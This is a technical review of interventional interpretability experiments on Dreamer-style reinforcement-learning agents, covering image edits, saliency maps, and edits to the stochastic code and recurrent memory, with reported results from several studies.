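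Perturbing the first half of the episode did more harm than perturbing the second half. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to errors stored in the recurrent state. But their scores come from live runs, where an early mistake can also leave the robot in a bad position. A walker that has fallen over has trouble even if its memory is accurate. Replaying the same actions in both runs would separate the two explanations.

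In a four-lane CARLA driving task, increasing the share of corrupted frames also generally hurt performance more than making the corruption stronger.

### What a changed action shows

If the action changes, the experimenter has learned how the agent responds to an input, for example that with this history it swerves when the screen shows an obstacle. Users of the agent often want to know this, since the agent receives only images. But the experimenter still doesn't know which part of the agent caused the change, because the encoder, the memory and the actor all contribute to the response.

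Déletang and colleagues trained a recurrent agent to collect a reward that always lay in the southern quadrant of a room, then moved the reward. The agent collected it 98.6% of the time in the south, 71.1% in the west, 50.7% in the east and 23.0% in the north. Tests in the south alone would have missed this failure. But the results don't show whether the agent failed to recognize a reward in the north or recognized it and had never learned to go there.

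If the action doesn't change, the encoder may have lost the edited feature, the memory may have outweighed it, or the actor may not use it. Surprise and a readout of z' can help narrow down the cause.

One common kind of saliency map is an older use of the one-frame edit. A researcher blurs or covers one patch of the image at a time and colors each patch by how much the agent's output changes. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims that researchers had made about agents from saliency maps of various kinds. Only three came with additional or more direct experimental evidence. They then tested some such explanations by changing the state of the game itself.

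In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, the maps highlighted a tunnel through the wall of bricks, which fits a popular explanation that the agent learns to aim for tunnels. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways with the tunnel intact, the highlight weakened in one direction and strengthened in the other, so it depended on more than the tunnel. In Amidar, a maze game, the maps highlighted the displayed score. Randomizing, freezing or otherwise altering the score display changed the agent's reward, usually because the agent died early, but hardly changed the highlight. Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but can't establish them.

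Their agents were feed-forward networks, and they warned that repeated interventions would not work well on recurrent agents, because those can memorize. In a Dreamer agent, each covered patch would still affect h in later tests if the agent kept running between them. The experimenter can avoid this by restoring the same saved state before covering each patch.

Zhang and colleagues made such maps for their four agents at frame 20 of an arm-reaching task by covering each patch of the image and measuring how far the actor's mean action moved. Almost invisible perturbations changed the maps. For the Dreamer agent, the share of saliency on the target fell from 3.4% to an average of 2.1%. The researchers treat the maps only as complementary evidence because they come from a single frame. The maps' sensitivity to almost invisible changes is another reason for caution.

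### Features that are hard to edit in an image

A feature may matter to the agent after it has left the screen. In another maze that Déletang and colleagues built, a patch of grass or sand at the start indicates whether the reward is at the left or right end, and the agent sees only one tile around it. When the agent reaches the fork, the cue is no longer in the frame.

If the experimenter edited only the frames in which the cue was visible and replayed the rest of the recording, the later frames would still contain evidence of the original cue. Both agents in this experiment moved to the correct side of the corridor at least 98% of the time, so after a switch from grass to sand, the recording would still show the agent walking along the left wall.

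One of the two agents had no internal memory and relied on that position. When the researchers pushed the agents to the opposite wall, the memoryless agent reached the correct end only 10.7% of the time after grass and 0.4% after sand, while the agent with recurrent memory still succeeded 99.6% of the time. Replaying a recording with only the cue changed can therefore give a Dreamer agent a contradictory history. Running the maze again from the edited cue gives a consistent history, but the agent's actions will then differ from those in the recording.

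A belief about something the agent hasn't seen is even harder to edit. In the same maze, the reward is out of view when the agent chooses a side, so no pixels represent it, and the experimenter can change only the cue. If the agent then goes the other way, the experimenter can't tell from this whether it has a belief about where the reward is or has learned to turn left after grass without representing the reward at all.

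A world model may fail to encode an object that was absent from training. When Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues introduced lava into MiniGrid, DreamerV2's reconstruction departed from the real screen. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) likewise notes that DreamerV3's reconstructions deteriorate quickly outside its training data. Before interpreting why an agent walked into lava painted onto the screen, the experimenter can decode (h, z') to look for this failure.

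Edits can also change more than the experimenter intends. Atrey and colleagues distinguish "distortion" edits, which change pixels but not the game state, from "fat-hand" edits, which alter other relevant aspects of the game. Their example of a fat-hand edit is teleporting the player, which also changes the distance to every enemy, so re-rendering doesn't remove the problem.

Even irrelevant visual changes can affect a Dreamer agent. *VIGOR* reports tests of DreamerV3 with unfamiliar backgrounds, lighting, colors and camera positions. DreamerV3's KL terms compare the posterior and prior for one stream of images, so they don't require two views of the same scene to have similar codes. Training a modified version to make those codes agree raised the average score on six control tasks from 635 to 768, but the score on a robotic lifting task fell from 24 to 13.

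The code for an edited image may also not match what a person sees in it. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) describes small perturbations that shift R2-Dreamer's code toward the code for a different state of a reaching task. This shows that visual similarity to a person is a poor guide to similarity in z, although nobody retouching a ball would deliberately produce such a perturbation.

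Random noise of the same size is a weak control for these side effects. Across ten control tasks, the Dreamer agent in the *ARB4WM* tests averaged 0.804 under random noise and 0.402 under images chosen to contradict memory, with the same limits on each pixel. The traces of retouching have structure, so they could affect the agent more than noise does. A closer control repeats the retouching without the intended change, such as erasing the ball and painting it back in the same place. If the action still changes, the retouching caused it.

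### Reverse world models

All of these experiments start with an edit and look for a change in the action. One can also start with an action and ask how the scene would have to differ for the agent to choose it. In work on classifiers, the smallest such change to the input is called a counterfactual explanation. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this definition doesn't carry over directly to agents that act in sequence and have goals and plans. For a Dreamer agent, a minimal change to the image may also not be enough, because the actor's input includes memory.

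Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, generate such scenes by adding a second model, called a reverse world model, to DreamerV3. Suppose a user wanted the agent to take action a* instead of the action it took. The ordinary world model predicts the state that would have followed a*. The reverse world model then predicts a preceding state from that state and a*, and decodes it into an image for the user.

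The reverse model trains alongside the ordinary one on the same stored experience. For each sampled sequence, the researchers drop the reward and continuation data, reverse the order of the steps, and shift the actions so that each image is paired with the action that led to it. The reverse model learns to predict the earlier state, using the usual dynamics and representation losses and an image-reconstruction loss. Each model has 25 million parameters.

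For the test, Singh and colleagues modified the survival game Crafter so that an agent had to make coffee from a fictional recipe, with ingredients such as lava. They trained four agents, each in a fixed 15-by-15 world, and overfitted them so that small changes would make them fail. They then removed, moved or blocked an object and recorded what happened. In a study with 70 people, those who saw the video, snapshots and generated images identified the change 64.86% of the time, compared with 26.52% for those who saw only the video and snapshots.

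The study shows that the images help people work out what had changed. It didn't test whether the agent would take the wanted action if it received the generated image, and the training method doesn't guarantee that it would. An ideal reverse model would learn

```
p(s_t | s_{t+1}, a_t) ∝ p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) · π_data(a_t | s_t) · p_data(s_t)
```

where π_data is the mixture of policies that produced the stored experience and p_data is how often each state occurs in it. The agent's preference enters only through π_data, which includes older versions of the policy. A state can score highly because it is common or because a* reliably leads from it to the desired next state, even if the current actor would usually do something else there. The overfitted agents may have hidden this difference, since an agent that follows nearly the same route every time has few other states from which it took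 a*.

Running the generated image through the normal encoder and reading the actor's output would test the explanation directly. But the recurrent state would still contain information from the original scene, so a fair test would also need a history that leads up to the generated image.

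## Editing the stochastic state

Overwriting z inside the model gives an experimenter more control than editing the image, because the encoder determines how an image edit changes z. In DreamerV2 and DreamerV3, "editing z" can mean editing the logits, the probabilities computed from them, or the code sampled from those probabilities. Of these, the actor receives only the sampled code, so an edit to the logits or probabilities affects it only if the sample changes.

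### Logits, probabilities and the sampled code

For one categorical variable with K classes, DreamerV3 goes through these steps:

```
logits          l_1, ..., l_K                    any real numbers
probabilities   p_i = 0.99 · exp(l_i) / Σ_j exp(l_j) + 0.01 / K
sampled code    the class i with the largest  log p_i + g_i
```

The g_i are random numbers drawn from a Gumbel distribution, so class i is selected with probability exactly p_i. The DreamerV3 model in *RolloutFaith* samples this way. With shared noise, the edited and unedited runs use the same g_i.

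Suppose a variable has four classes with logits 2, 1, 0 and 0. The probabilities are then 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. Adding 2 to the second logit changes them to 0.25, 0.68, 0.03 and 0.03. With shared noise, the sampled class changes in about 45% of draws. In the other 55%, both runs have the same code and stay identical from then on. A single pair of runs could therefore suggest that the edit has a large effect or that it has none.

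Hafner and colleagues added the 1% uniform mixture to DreamerV3 after occasionally seeing spikes in the KL losses. Because the mixture leaves every class some probability, an experimenter can fix the code completely by overwriting the sample, but not by editing the logits. Suppose they edit the logits of 32 variables, each with 16 classes, until one class in each is practically certain. After the mixture, each variable still samples another class about 0.9% of the time, so about 26% of the sampled codes differ from the intended one in at least one variable.

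| Object edited | What the experimenter can choose | What remains random in z |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logits | any real numbers | the class of every variable |
| Probabilities, after the mixture | non-negative numbers that add up to 1 for each variable | the class, unless one class has probability 1 |
| Sampled code | one class for each variable | nothing |

Researchers sometimes use the probabilities in place of the sample. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* represents each DreamerV3 state by 512 entries of h and 1,024 softmax probabilities. This works well for comparing states, but the actor was never trained on fractional inputs like these.

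### One class per variable

Categorical codes are harder to edit than the first Dreamer's Gaussian ones, but they seem to make better agents. Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV2 on 55 Atari games and found that it did better with categorical codes on 42 and worse on 8. They didn't know why, but one of their hypotheses is that a categorical prior predicts better when the next image could be any of several very different images.

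Each variable holds exactly one class, so the experimenter can't switch a class on without switching another off. For example, the experimenter might set a variable to class 5 because that class tends to appear with an obstacle. This also removes the variable's previous class, which may have encoded something about the floor.

The network can also spread a feature over several variables and use one variable for several features, because the decoder, the reward head and the actor all take the whole code together with h, and nothing in the training losses ties one feature to one variable. It has to spread a feature that needs more bits than one variable can hold. For example, specifying a position on a 64-by-64 grid takes 12 bits, and a variable with 16 classes can hold at most 4, so z would need at least three variables to encode the position if h carried no information about it.

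Once the model has computed the variables' probabilities, it samples each variable independently, so a partial edit to the logits is risky. Suppose a model encodes an obstacle on the left as class 3 in two variables and an obstacle on the right as class 7 in both. If an experimenter gives classes 3 and 7 a probability of 0.5 each in both variables, half of the samples will combine a 3 with a 7, which may not correspond to any scene. If a feature depends on five variables and an edit switches each with probability 0.9, all five will switch in only 59% of samples.

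Copying the whole code from a donor state keeps the variables consistent with each other, but it also brings over everything else the donor's code contains. To find out which variables matter, the experimenter can copy them one at a time, which takes 32 tests. If a feature depends on two variables together, copying either one alone may have no effect, and testing every pair takes another 496 tests.

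With 32 variables of 16 classes there are 2^128 possible codes, about 3.4 × 10^38, and training covers a tiny fraction of them. A simple way to judge an edited code z' is to ask how likely the encoder would have been to produce it:

```
log q(z' | h, x) = Σ_i log q_i(z'_i | h, x)
```

The sum runs over the 32 variables. Because of the uniform mixture, no term can fall below about -7.4 when there are 16 classes, so the sum is always finite. If the sum is far lower than for ordinary samples, the edit has created a state that the agent would almost never reach from that memory and image. A strange action in that state is weak evidence about normal behavior.

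### Averaging over samples

Because the code is random, the effect of a logit edit on an action is an average:

```
effect on action a = (1/N) Σ_n [ π(a | h, z'_n) - π(a | h, z_n) ]
```

Here z'_n and z_n are the n-th samples with and without the edit, drawn with the same noise. The averaging has to come after the actor because the actor is nonlinear, so averaging the codes first would give a different result.

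For example, let z be a single variable that is either 0 or 1, and let the log-odds of braking be 6z - 4. The agent brakes with probability 2% when z = 0 and 88% when z = 1. If the two values are equally likely, it brakes 45% of the time. Passing the average, z = 0.5, to the actor gives a braking probability of 27%.

When the edit changes the probabilities of just one variable, the experimenter can avoid sampling that variable. For each draw of the other 31, they can compute the actor's output for every class of the edited variable and average the outputs, weighted by the class probabilities.

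### Where a simple readout finds a task variable

An experimenter has to find a feature before editing it. The table below gives the full results of the DreamerV3 test by Vakalis, in which a simple readout found a task variable in the posterior logits but not in the sample. The paper's main readout is ridge regression, a linear fit that penalizes large weights. The test covered four checkpoints, labeled by "query-loss scale" ("query" is the paper's term for the task variable), with 2,048 starting states for each checkpoint and each part of the state.

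| Part of the state | Scale 1 | Scale 4 | Scale 16 | Scale 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Posterior logits, centered | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Posterior probabilities | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Sampled code | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Most likely class of each variable | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| h | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| h joined to the sampled code | fail | fail | fail | fail |

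Adding the same number to all the logits of a variable leaves its probabilities unchanged, and centering removes that arbitrary offset. Undoing any mixture, taking logarithms and subtracting the mean therefore recovers the centered logits from the probabilities. When the probabilities failed at scales 1 and 4, they still contained the information, but in a form the readout couldn't use. Sampling does discard information, because a single code shows only which class was selected, not how close the others were.

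More samples recover some of that information. When Vakalis drew up to 1,024 samples in each of four training runs, the approximation to the exact logits improved steadily, but the readout never passed in all four runs, possibly because logits depend on the logarithms of small probabilities, which are hard to estimate by counting. If a variable has 32 classes, the mixture gives each class a probability of at least about 0.0003, and a class at that minimum appears about once in 3,200 draws.

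The actor receives h and one sample, and might still extract the variable because it is a nonlinear network. In *Understanding the limits of latent world models*, small neural networks decoded cart and pole velocities from DreamerV3 agents trained on images, with 9.5% of the error of a control trained on shuffled targets. But these networks took the probabilities as input, so this result doesn't show how much one sample retains.

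Vakalis read the states but did not edit them. The results still point to a problem with using the same readout to design an edit and to check it. Moving the logits in the direction that the readout favors always raises the readout's output, even if no variable switches class and the actor's input stays the same. Comparing the sampled codes before and after the edit would show whether they changed. The DreamerV3 test also does not show whether the model carries the variable forward correctly, because the paper's audit of imagined action effects used other models.

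### Editing the logits and watching the rollout

*RolloutFaith* edited the logits and followed the consequences for several steps. It covers three world models: DreamerV3; STORM, which has categorical codes but uses a transformer for memory; and DIAMOND, which generates each new image with a diffusion model. The tasks were Crafter, Cartpole and CoinRun, a platform game with procedurally generated levels. The researchers made edits at 229 points, which they call events, from 133 independent sources: 38 Crafter episodes, 48 Cartpole episodes and 47 CoinRun levels. They repeated each with three noise seeds.

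Each DreamerV3 trial changed the prior's logits once, after four unedited predictions, and left h unchanged at that step. The model then predicted eight more steps under the recorded actions. The reference edit took its new logits from the posterior, so they contained information from a real image that the model would not have during imagination. Its result indicates how much a correct z can help when h keeps any accumulated errors.

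The researchers scored the predicted pictures. On Crafter, the score is the accuracy of the map tiles, weighted by tile type. On Cartpole, it is the overlap between the predicted and the real cart and pole. On CoinRun, it is how well the picture separates solid ground from empty space. All three scores run from 0 to 100, but they are not comparable across tasks.

A trained actor collected the Crafter and Cartpole recordings, but the researchers did not measure what it would have done in the edited states.

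Scoring pictures also limits which features one can study. The researchers first planned to track the ball in Breakout, but their detector found a ball in none of 1,992 frames predicted by DreamerV3, compared with 86% of those predicted by DIAMOND, so they used CoinRun instead.

The reference edit improved DreamerV3's images on all three tasks. The table gives the gains over unedited predictions in percentage points, with 95% intervals in parentheses.

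| Task | At the edited step | Average over the next 8 steps | At the 8th step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crafter | 2.71 (1.74 to 3.81) | 1.24 (0.75 to 1.78) | 0.74 (0.01 to 1.51) |
| Cartpole | 0.52 (0.29 to 0.78) | 0.92 (0.64 to 1.20) | 0.91 (0.50 to 1.34) |
| CoinRun | 1.06 (0.78 to 1.38) | 1.20 (0.76 to 1.77) | 1.18 (0.64 to 1.91) |

The gain faded on Crafter and persisted on the other two tasks. It was small compared with the other models' gains; for example, the same kind of edit immediately improved STORM's Cartpole pictures by 12.05 points. DreamerV3 may have had less to correct, at least on CoinRun, where its unedited predictions scored 94.2 on a set of development levels, leaving less than 6 points to gain.

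Random edits of the same size did not help: they changed the score over the eight later steps by -0.13 points on Crafter and -0.01 on CoinRun. On Crafter, the researchers also tried reference logits from an image eight steps out of date. This edit was about as large as before, but it lowered the score at the edited step by 0.48 points, and later steps gained only 0.42. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about the current image.

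The benefit also depended on how varied the actions were after the edit. In the Crafter recordings, the later gain was 0.63 points where the actions varied less and 1.99 points where they varied more.

### Ten fitted editors

An experimenter who wants to change a feature usually has no correct logits to copy. The researchers therefore fitted ten editors, procedures that compute a change to the logits from training examples:

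```
new logits = old logits + cap(α · d)
```

Here d is the editor's proposed change, α is a strength the researchers chose on validation data, and the cap limits the size of the edit. Most of the editors also received a request, which described the desired picture. For Cartpole, the request gave the location, tilt and size of the cart-and-pole shape in the current real frame.

| Editor | How it computes the change | Crafter | Cartpole | CoinRun |
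| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean delta | average correction in the training examples | -0.13 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Difference of means | contrast between examples with high and low values of a feature | -0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Inverse probe | inverts a linear readout to obtain the requested features | 0.19 | -0.03 | -0.07 |
| Normalized probe | combines the readout's directions, scaled to equal length | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
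| PCA plus ridge | linear prediction within the eight main directions of past corrections | -0.15 | 1.02 | 0.37 |
| Carrier | the same, without adding the average correction | -0.10 | 1.09 | 0.38 |
| Nonlinear MLP | the same eight directions, with a small neural network | -0.02 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Immediate LoReFT | learned subspace, trained on the picture at the edited step | -0.12 | 3.22 | 0.30 |
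| Concept DAS | learned subspace, trained so that swapping its contents reproduces the reference picture | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Manifold | path through stored reference logits | -0.04 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| *Reference edit* | *copies the posterior's logits* | *1.24* | *0.92* | *1.20* |

The numbers are DreamerV3's average gains over the eight steps after the edit. On Crafter, no editor's 95% interval lies entirely above zero. On CoinRun, the best editor achieved about a third of the reference edit's gain. The two probe editors' readouts use the same picture descriptions as the evaluation, which should have given them an advantage but didn't help them much.

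An edit can fail because it is too small or because it points in the wrong direction. To tell these apart, the researchers rescaled the reference edit to the size of Immediate LoReFT's. On Crafter, this reduced the reference edit's later gain from 1.24 to 0.38 points, while LoReFT's edit did slight harm at the same size. LoReFT's edit was therefore both too small and pointed in the wrong direction. On CoinRun, the rescaled reference edit gained 1.29 points and LoReFT's gained 0.30, so direction was the main problem.

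The editors also generalized poorly. In 68 of the 90 combinations of ten editors, three models and three tasks, the later gain was lower on the test data than on the validation data. In 25 of them, it went from a gain to a loss. For PCA plus ridge with DreamerV3 on Crafter, it fell from +0.55 to -0.15. Some decline was likely, because the researchers had chosen the settings that scored best in validation. They also had little data, with 15 training events and 6 validation events for Crafter.

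### The exception on Cartpole

A fitted editor beat the reference edit in only one of the nine combinations of model and task. On DreamerV3's Cartpole, Immediate LoReFT gained 3.22 points over the later steps, compared with 0.92 for the reference. The size of the edit doesn't explain the difference, since the reference edit gained only 1.18 when rescaled to LoReFT's size, and a random edit of that size gained 0.24. LoReFT also did better with each of the three noise seeds.

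LoReFT is a method that researchers developed for fine-tuning language models. Here it computes

```
d = Rᵀ ( W a + U r + b - R a )
```

where a is the array of 512 logits and r is the request. The matrix R reduces the logits to four or eight numbers, W a + U r + b gives the values that those numbers should have, and Rᵀ converts the difference back into a change in the logits. Training adjusts R, W, U and b to reduce the error in the decoded picture. Sampling a class has no useful gradient, so training uses the sampled code when it computes the picture and the gradient of smooth probabilities when it computes the update. DreamerV3 itself learns through its samples in much the same way.

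In another control, the researchers requested no change by setting the requested description to that of the picture the model had already predicted. Immediate LoReFT again gained 3.22 points, so its improvement did not depend on the requested change. The request enters the formula only through U r, and if training left that term with little influence, the edit would be nearly the same for any request. The carrier's gain on CoinRun, by contrast, dropped from 0.38 to 0.08 in this control.

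LoReFT may have learned to correct an error that DreamerV3 regularly makes on Cartpole, which would also help explain how LoReFT could do better than the reference. The posterior's logits are right for the current image, but h still contains errors from four steps of prediction. An editor trained on the picture can find logits that compensate for those errors, even if the encoder would never produce them. The resulting code could help the decoder draw the cart and pole but be unlike those the actor was trained on. In any case, the 3.22 points are not evidence that an experimenter can use this editor to set the pole to a chosen angle.

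### Undoing one part of the state

Trials of 24 steps provide the evidence that h carries an edit to z forward. One step after the edit, when both z and h can differ from the unedited run, the researchers replaced one of them with its value from that run and let the model continue. The table gives the average gain over steps 9 to 24 in DreamerV3.

| Task and edit | Nothing restored | z restored | h restored |
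| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crafter, reference | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Cartpole, reference | 1.22 | 1.09 | 0.12 |
| CoinRun, reference | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| Cartpole, Immediate LoReFT | 4.75 | 4.74 | 0.20 |

On Cartpole, 89% of the reference edit's later gain remained after restoring z, compared with 10% after restoring h. The pattern was weaker on Crafter, where the figures were 78% and 28%. To cancel an edit to z, an experimenter therefore has to restore z before the next memory update or restore h as well.

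Restoring only one part creates a mixed state, with h from one run and z from another, and this mismatch could itself damage the predictions. The researchers checked for this on Cartpole by also restoring h after random edits of the same size. This caused a loss of 0.15 points, compared with 1.10 after the reference edit. The difference is 0.96 (95% interval 0.41 to 1.49), so the mismatch accounts for little of the loss. The researchers did not run this control for DreamerV3 on Crafter or CoinRun.

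The dominant role of h is specific to this architecture. In STORM on Cartpole, restoring the code reduced the reference edit's later gain from 5.54 points to 2.44, and restoring the transformer's memory reduced it to 2.74, so both carried a substantial part of the effect. In DIAMOND, which has no recurrent state, the effect was carried mainly by the newest generated image.

All of these rollouts are imagined, so an edit that lasts 24 steps here could disappear much sooner in an agent that receives new images.

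### Training an editor on later predictions

Immediate LoReFT trains only on the picture at the edited step, although most of its effect comes afterwards. The researchers also built Delayed LoReFT, which has the same form but trains on the four predictions after the edit:

```
loss = (1/4) Σ_{k=1..4} error( predicted picture at step k, real picture at step k )
```

The world model's weights stay frozen, and the gradients pass back through its four transitions to the editor. In DreamerV3, the change made little difference over the next eight steps:

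| Task | Immediate, next 8 steps | Delayed, next 8 steps | Immediate, steps 17 to 24 | Delayed, steps 17 to 24 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crafter | -0.12 | -0.17 | -0.16 | -0.23 |
| Cartpole | 3.22 | 3.46 | 4.56 | 4.89 |
| CoinRun | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.67 |

Across all three models, Delayed LoReFT beat the immediate version in 3 of 9 combinations at the edited step, 5 of 9 over the next eight steps, and 6 of 9 over steps 17 to 24. It helped most clearly with DIAMOND on Cartpole, where it raised the gain over eight steps from 0.32 to 3.24 points. But on CoinRun it made DIAMOND's picture at the edited step 8.67 points worse.

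The researchers also ran the control with no requested change on this editor. On Cartpole, Delayed LoReFT gained 3.46 points in DreamerV3 and 3.24 in DIAMOND, exactly as much as with a real request. Training on later pictures made the correction last somewhat longer on Cartpole, but it did not make the edit depend on the request.

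## Editing the deterministic recurrent state

In DreamerV3, an edit to the stochastic state z lasts mainly because the deterministic recurrent state h carries it forward. An experimenter can also edit h directly, which changes what the agent has retained from earlier steps. The closest experiments that measured behavior used recurrent agents without a world model.

### What h holds

A Dreamer agent's z can contain information about the past only if the encoder takes it from h. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) explains that giving the encoder h as well as the image lets Dreamer estimate its situation from partial observations.

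Many things that matter to an agent can be missing from the current image. An enemy may have walked behind a wall. A traffic light looks the same whether it has been red for 5 steps or 25. An agent that has to press two switches in order may see the same corridor before and after pressing the first. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) describes a non-Dreamer model that estimates task progress from camera images. Like Dreamer, it uses a gated memory. The memory has eight slots per camera, and its gate takes the gap between frames as one of its inputs.

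Before an RSSM samples z_t, its only record of the past is h_t, which holds earlier z's and actions in compressed form. Replacing h_t at this point therefore replaces everything the agent has retained from its history. By contrast, *TransDreamerV3* (2025) swaps the GRU for a transformer that has direct access to every earlier z and action.

h also contains a forecast. The prior computes its distribution over z_t from h_t alone, so h_t has to contain whatever the model can predict about the current image. That forecast may be poor or hard to read: the simple readout that Vakalis used failed on h.

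### How long an edit lasts

*Orthogonal Gated Recurrent Unit with Neumann-Cayley Transformation* (2022) gives the equations of a GRU. With tanh as the activation function and i_t for the input, which in Dreamer comes from z_{t-1} and a_{t-1}, they are:

```
reset gate     r_t = σ(W_r i_t + U_r h_{t-1} + b_r)
update gate    u_t = σ(W_u i_t + U_u h_{t-1} + b_u)
candidate      c_t = tanh(W_c i_t + U_c (r_t * h_{t-1}) + b_c)
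new memory     h_t = (1 - u_t) * h_{t-1} + u_t * c_t
```

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and * multiplies vectors entry by entry. Each entry of h has its own update gate. At u = 0 the entry keeps its old value, and at u = 1 the candidate replaces it. (Some implementations swap u and 1 - u, so it is worth checking the code before interpreting a gate.)

Suppose an experimenter adds 1 to one entry of h. If the gate stays at u and nothing else responds to the change, (1 - u)^k of the edit remains after k steps.

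| Update gate u | Left after 1 step | Left after 10 steps | Left after 50 steps | Steps until half is left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 99% | 90% | 61% | 69 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 60% | 8% | 14 |
| 0.2 | 80% | 11% | 0.001% | 3 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.1% | practically none | 1 |

In practice the gate value u changes at every step, and the share left is the product of the (1 - u) terms. A single step with u near 1 can therefore remove most of what many earlier steps kept. After nine steps at u = 0.05 and one at u = 0.9, only about 6% is left.

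This is just the direct route, though. For a small edit δh, the full change at the next step is approximately

```
δh_t ≈ (1 - u_t) * δh_{t-1}  +  u_t * δc_t  +  (c_t - h_{t-1}) * δu_t
```

The second term arises because the candidate also depends on the old memory, and the third because the gate does. These terms can restore the edit or cancel it. With u = 0.5 and no change in the gate, an edit survives in full if the candidate shifts by the same amount as the memory, and disappears in one step if the candidate shifts by the opposite amount. The edit also affects the next z, which is part of the GRU's input one step later, and new images can correct the edit through z.

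The effect can also move to other parts of the memory. In their model of two colliding objects, Liu and Chen fitted linear approximations to the memory's updates and found that only about 1.6 to 2.8% of their edit's strength stayed within its four learned directions after one step. Most of the effect had spread through the rest of the memory, so tracking only the edited directions would have made the edit look almost gone. In a Dreamer agent, comparing the actor's probabilities in the edited and unedited runs would measure persistence better.

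### Before or after z, some of h or all of it

The simplest way to replace the deterministic state h in the run under study (the recipient) is to copy h from another run (the donor). The experimenter must then decide what to do with the stochastic state z.

| Copied from the donor | What the actor receives | What the action at that step shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| h, after the model samples z | donor's h, recipient's z | how the actor responds to h with the code fixed |
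| h, before the model samples z | donor's h, a new z for the recipient's image | how the agent responds to this image with a different past |
| h and z | donor's h and z | whether the copying works |

If the experimenter copies both h and z, the actor receives the same input as in the donor run, so its action probabilities must match. Copying both is therefore a useful test of the code. Liu and Chen ran a similar test before they tried smaller edits. Adding the whole difference between two memories to the first reproduced the second memory and its predicted future, within numerical tolerance, in all 1,536 test cases. In a live Dreamer agent, the steps after the copy are more informative because they show how quickly the recipient's images correct a state from another run.

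Copying h both before and after sampling shows how much of its effect goes through z. Let h_D be the donor's memory, h_R and z the recipient's state, and z' the code that the encoder computes from h_D and the recipient's image:

```
direct effect       π(a | h_D, z)  - π(a | h_R, z)
through the code    π(a | h_D, z') - π(a | h_D, z)
total               π(a | h_D, z') - π(a | h_R, z)
```

In the toy agent, setting h raised the probability of going right by 38 percentage points directly and by another 4 through the code. If the code is changed first and h second, the same 42 points divide into 12 through the code and 30 directly from h. Because the split depends on the order, it makes sense to report both orders or to use log-odds.

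*TransDreamerV3* removes h from the encoder's inputs, so the term "through the code" is zero at the edited step. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which Dreamer performed about as well with an encoder that used only the image. When the encoder doesn't receive h, editing h before the model samples z has the same effect as editing it after.

Editing only some entries of h would be more specific, but it's hard to know which to edit. The search is much larger than for the 32 variables of z, since an h with 512 entries has 130,816 pairs to test. A partial copy can also make the memory inconsistent. If many entries together record how long the light has been red, copying half of them from the donor may leave half corresponding to 5 steps and the other half to 25.

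Some unreachable values of the recurrent state h are easy to recognize. *ARROW* (2026), which builds on DreamerV3, uses a standard GRU with tanh activation. Each entry of h is therefore a weighted average of its starting value, normally 0, and past candidates between -1 and 1, so it always stays within that range. It also cannot change by more than 2u in one step, where u is the update gate's value for that entry. No history could produce an edited h with an entry outside the range. Passing this test proves little, because most vectors within the range are probably unreachable too. A complete h copied from a real run always passes.

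### A memory from one history and a code from another

Copying the donor's h into the recipient after the model samples z leaves h and z mismatched. If the ball in Pong is at the bottom left in the donor's game and at the top right in the recipient's, the actor receives an h that predicts the ball at the bottom left and a z that encodes it at the top right.

The actor is trained mostly on codes that are likely given the memory, so its response to a very unlikely pair of memory and code is an extrapolation. It might move the paddle toward either corner, or do something that neither run would have led to.

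If the paddle moves toward the bottom left, the actor is sensitive to h, because nothing else changed. This result doesn't show that the agent relies on memory more than on the screen in ordinary play, or what would happen if the ball really jumped across the screen. After a real jump, the encoder would compute a new z from the old memory and the new image. The same thing happens when the experimenter copies h *before* sampling z, which puts the agent in the state it would reach if its screen suddenly cut from the donor's game to the recipient's.

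Some mismatch between the memory and the code is normal, as when an enemy steps out from behind a wall. The experimenter can compute -log p(z | h_D), which is large when the code is unlikely given the donor's memory, and compare it with the same quantity for ordinary steps. If the values for the mismatched pairs fall within the ordinary range, the actor's response is easier to interpret.

The restoration tests in *RolloutFaith* allow a rough check of how much mixing harms DreamerV3's predictions. Restoring both h and z removes all of an edit's later gain. If mixing itself does no harm, the losses from restoring h and z separately should therefore add up to about that gain.

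| Task | Loss from restoring z | Loss from restoring h | Sum | Total gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crafter | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Cartpole | 0.14 | 1.10 | 1.24 | 1.22 |
| CoinRun | -0.01 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The sums are close to the totals, so mixing seems to have done little damage here, although other interactions between h and z could have hidden some damage. But the two runs differed only by an edit made one step earlier, and an h from a different episode would match z much less closely. The scores also measure predicted pictures, and the actor may be more sensitive to a mismatch than the decoder is. An experimenter can run the same check on the actor by computing its log-odds for all four combinations of donor and recipient h and z.

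### Editing the memory of a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid with walls. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent agent that learns to play directly from reward. The agent has three recurrent layers and runs them three times before each action. Each layer's memory, called the cell state, is an 8-by-8 grid that matches the board, with 32 numbers for each square.

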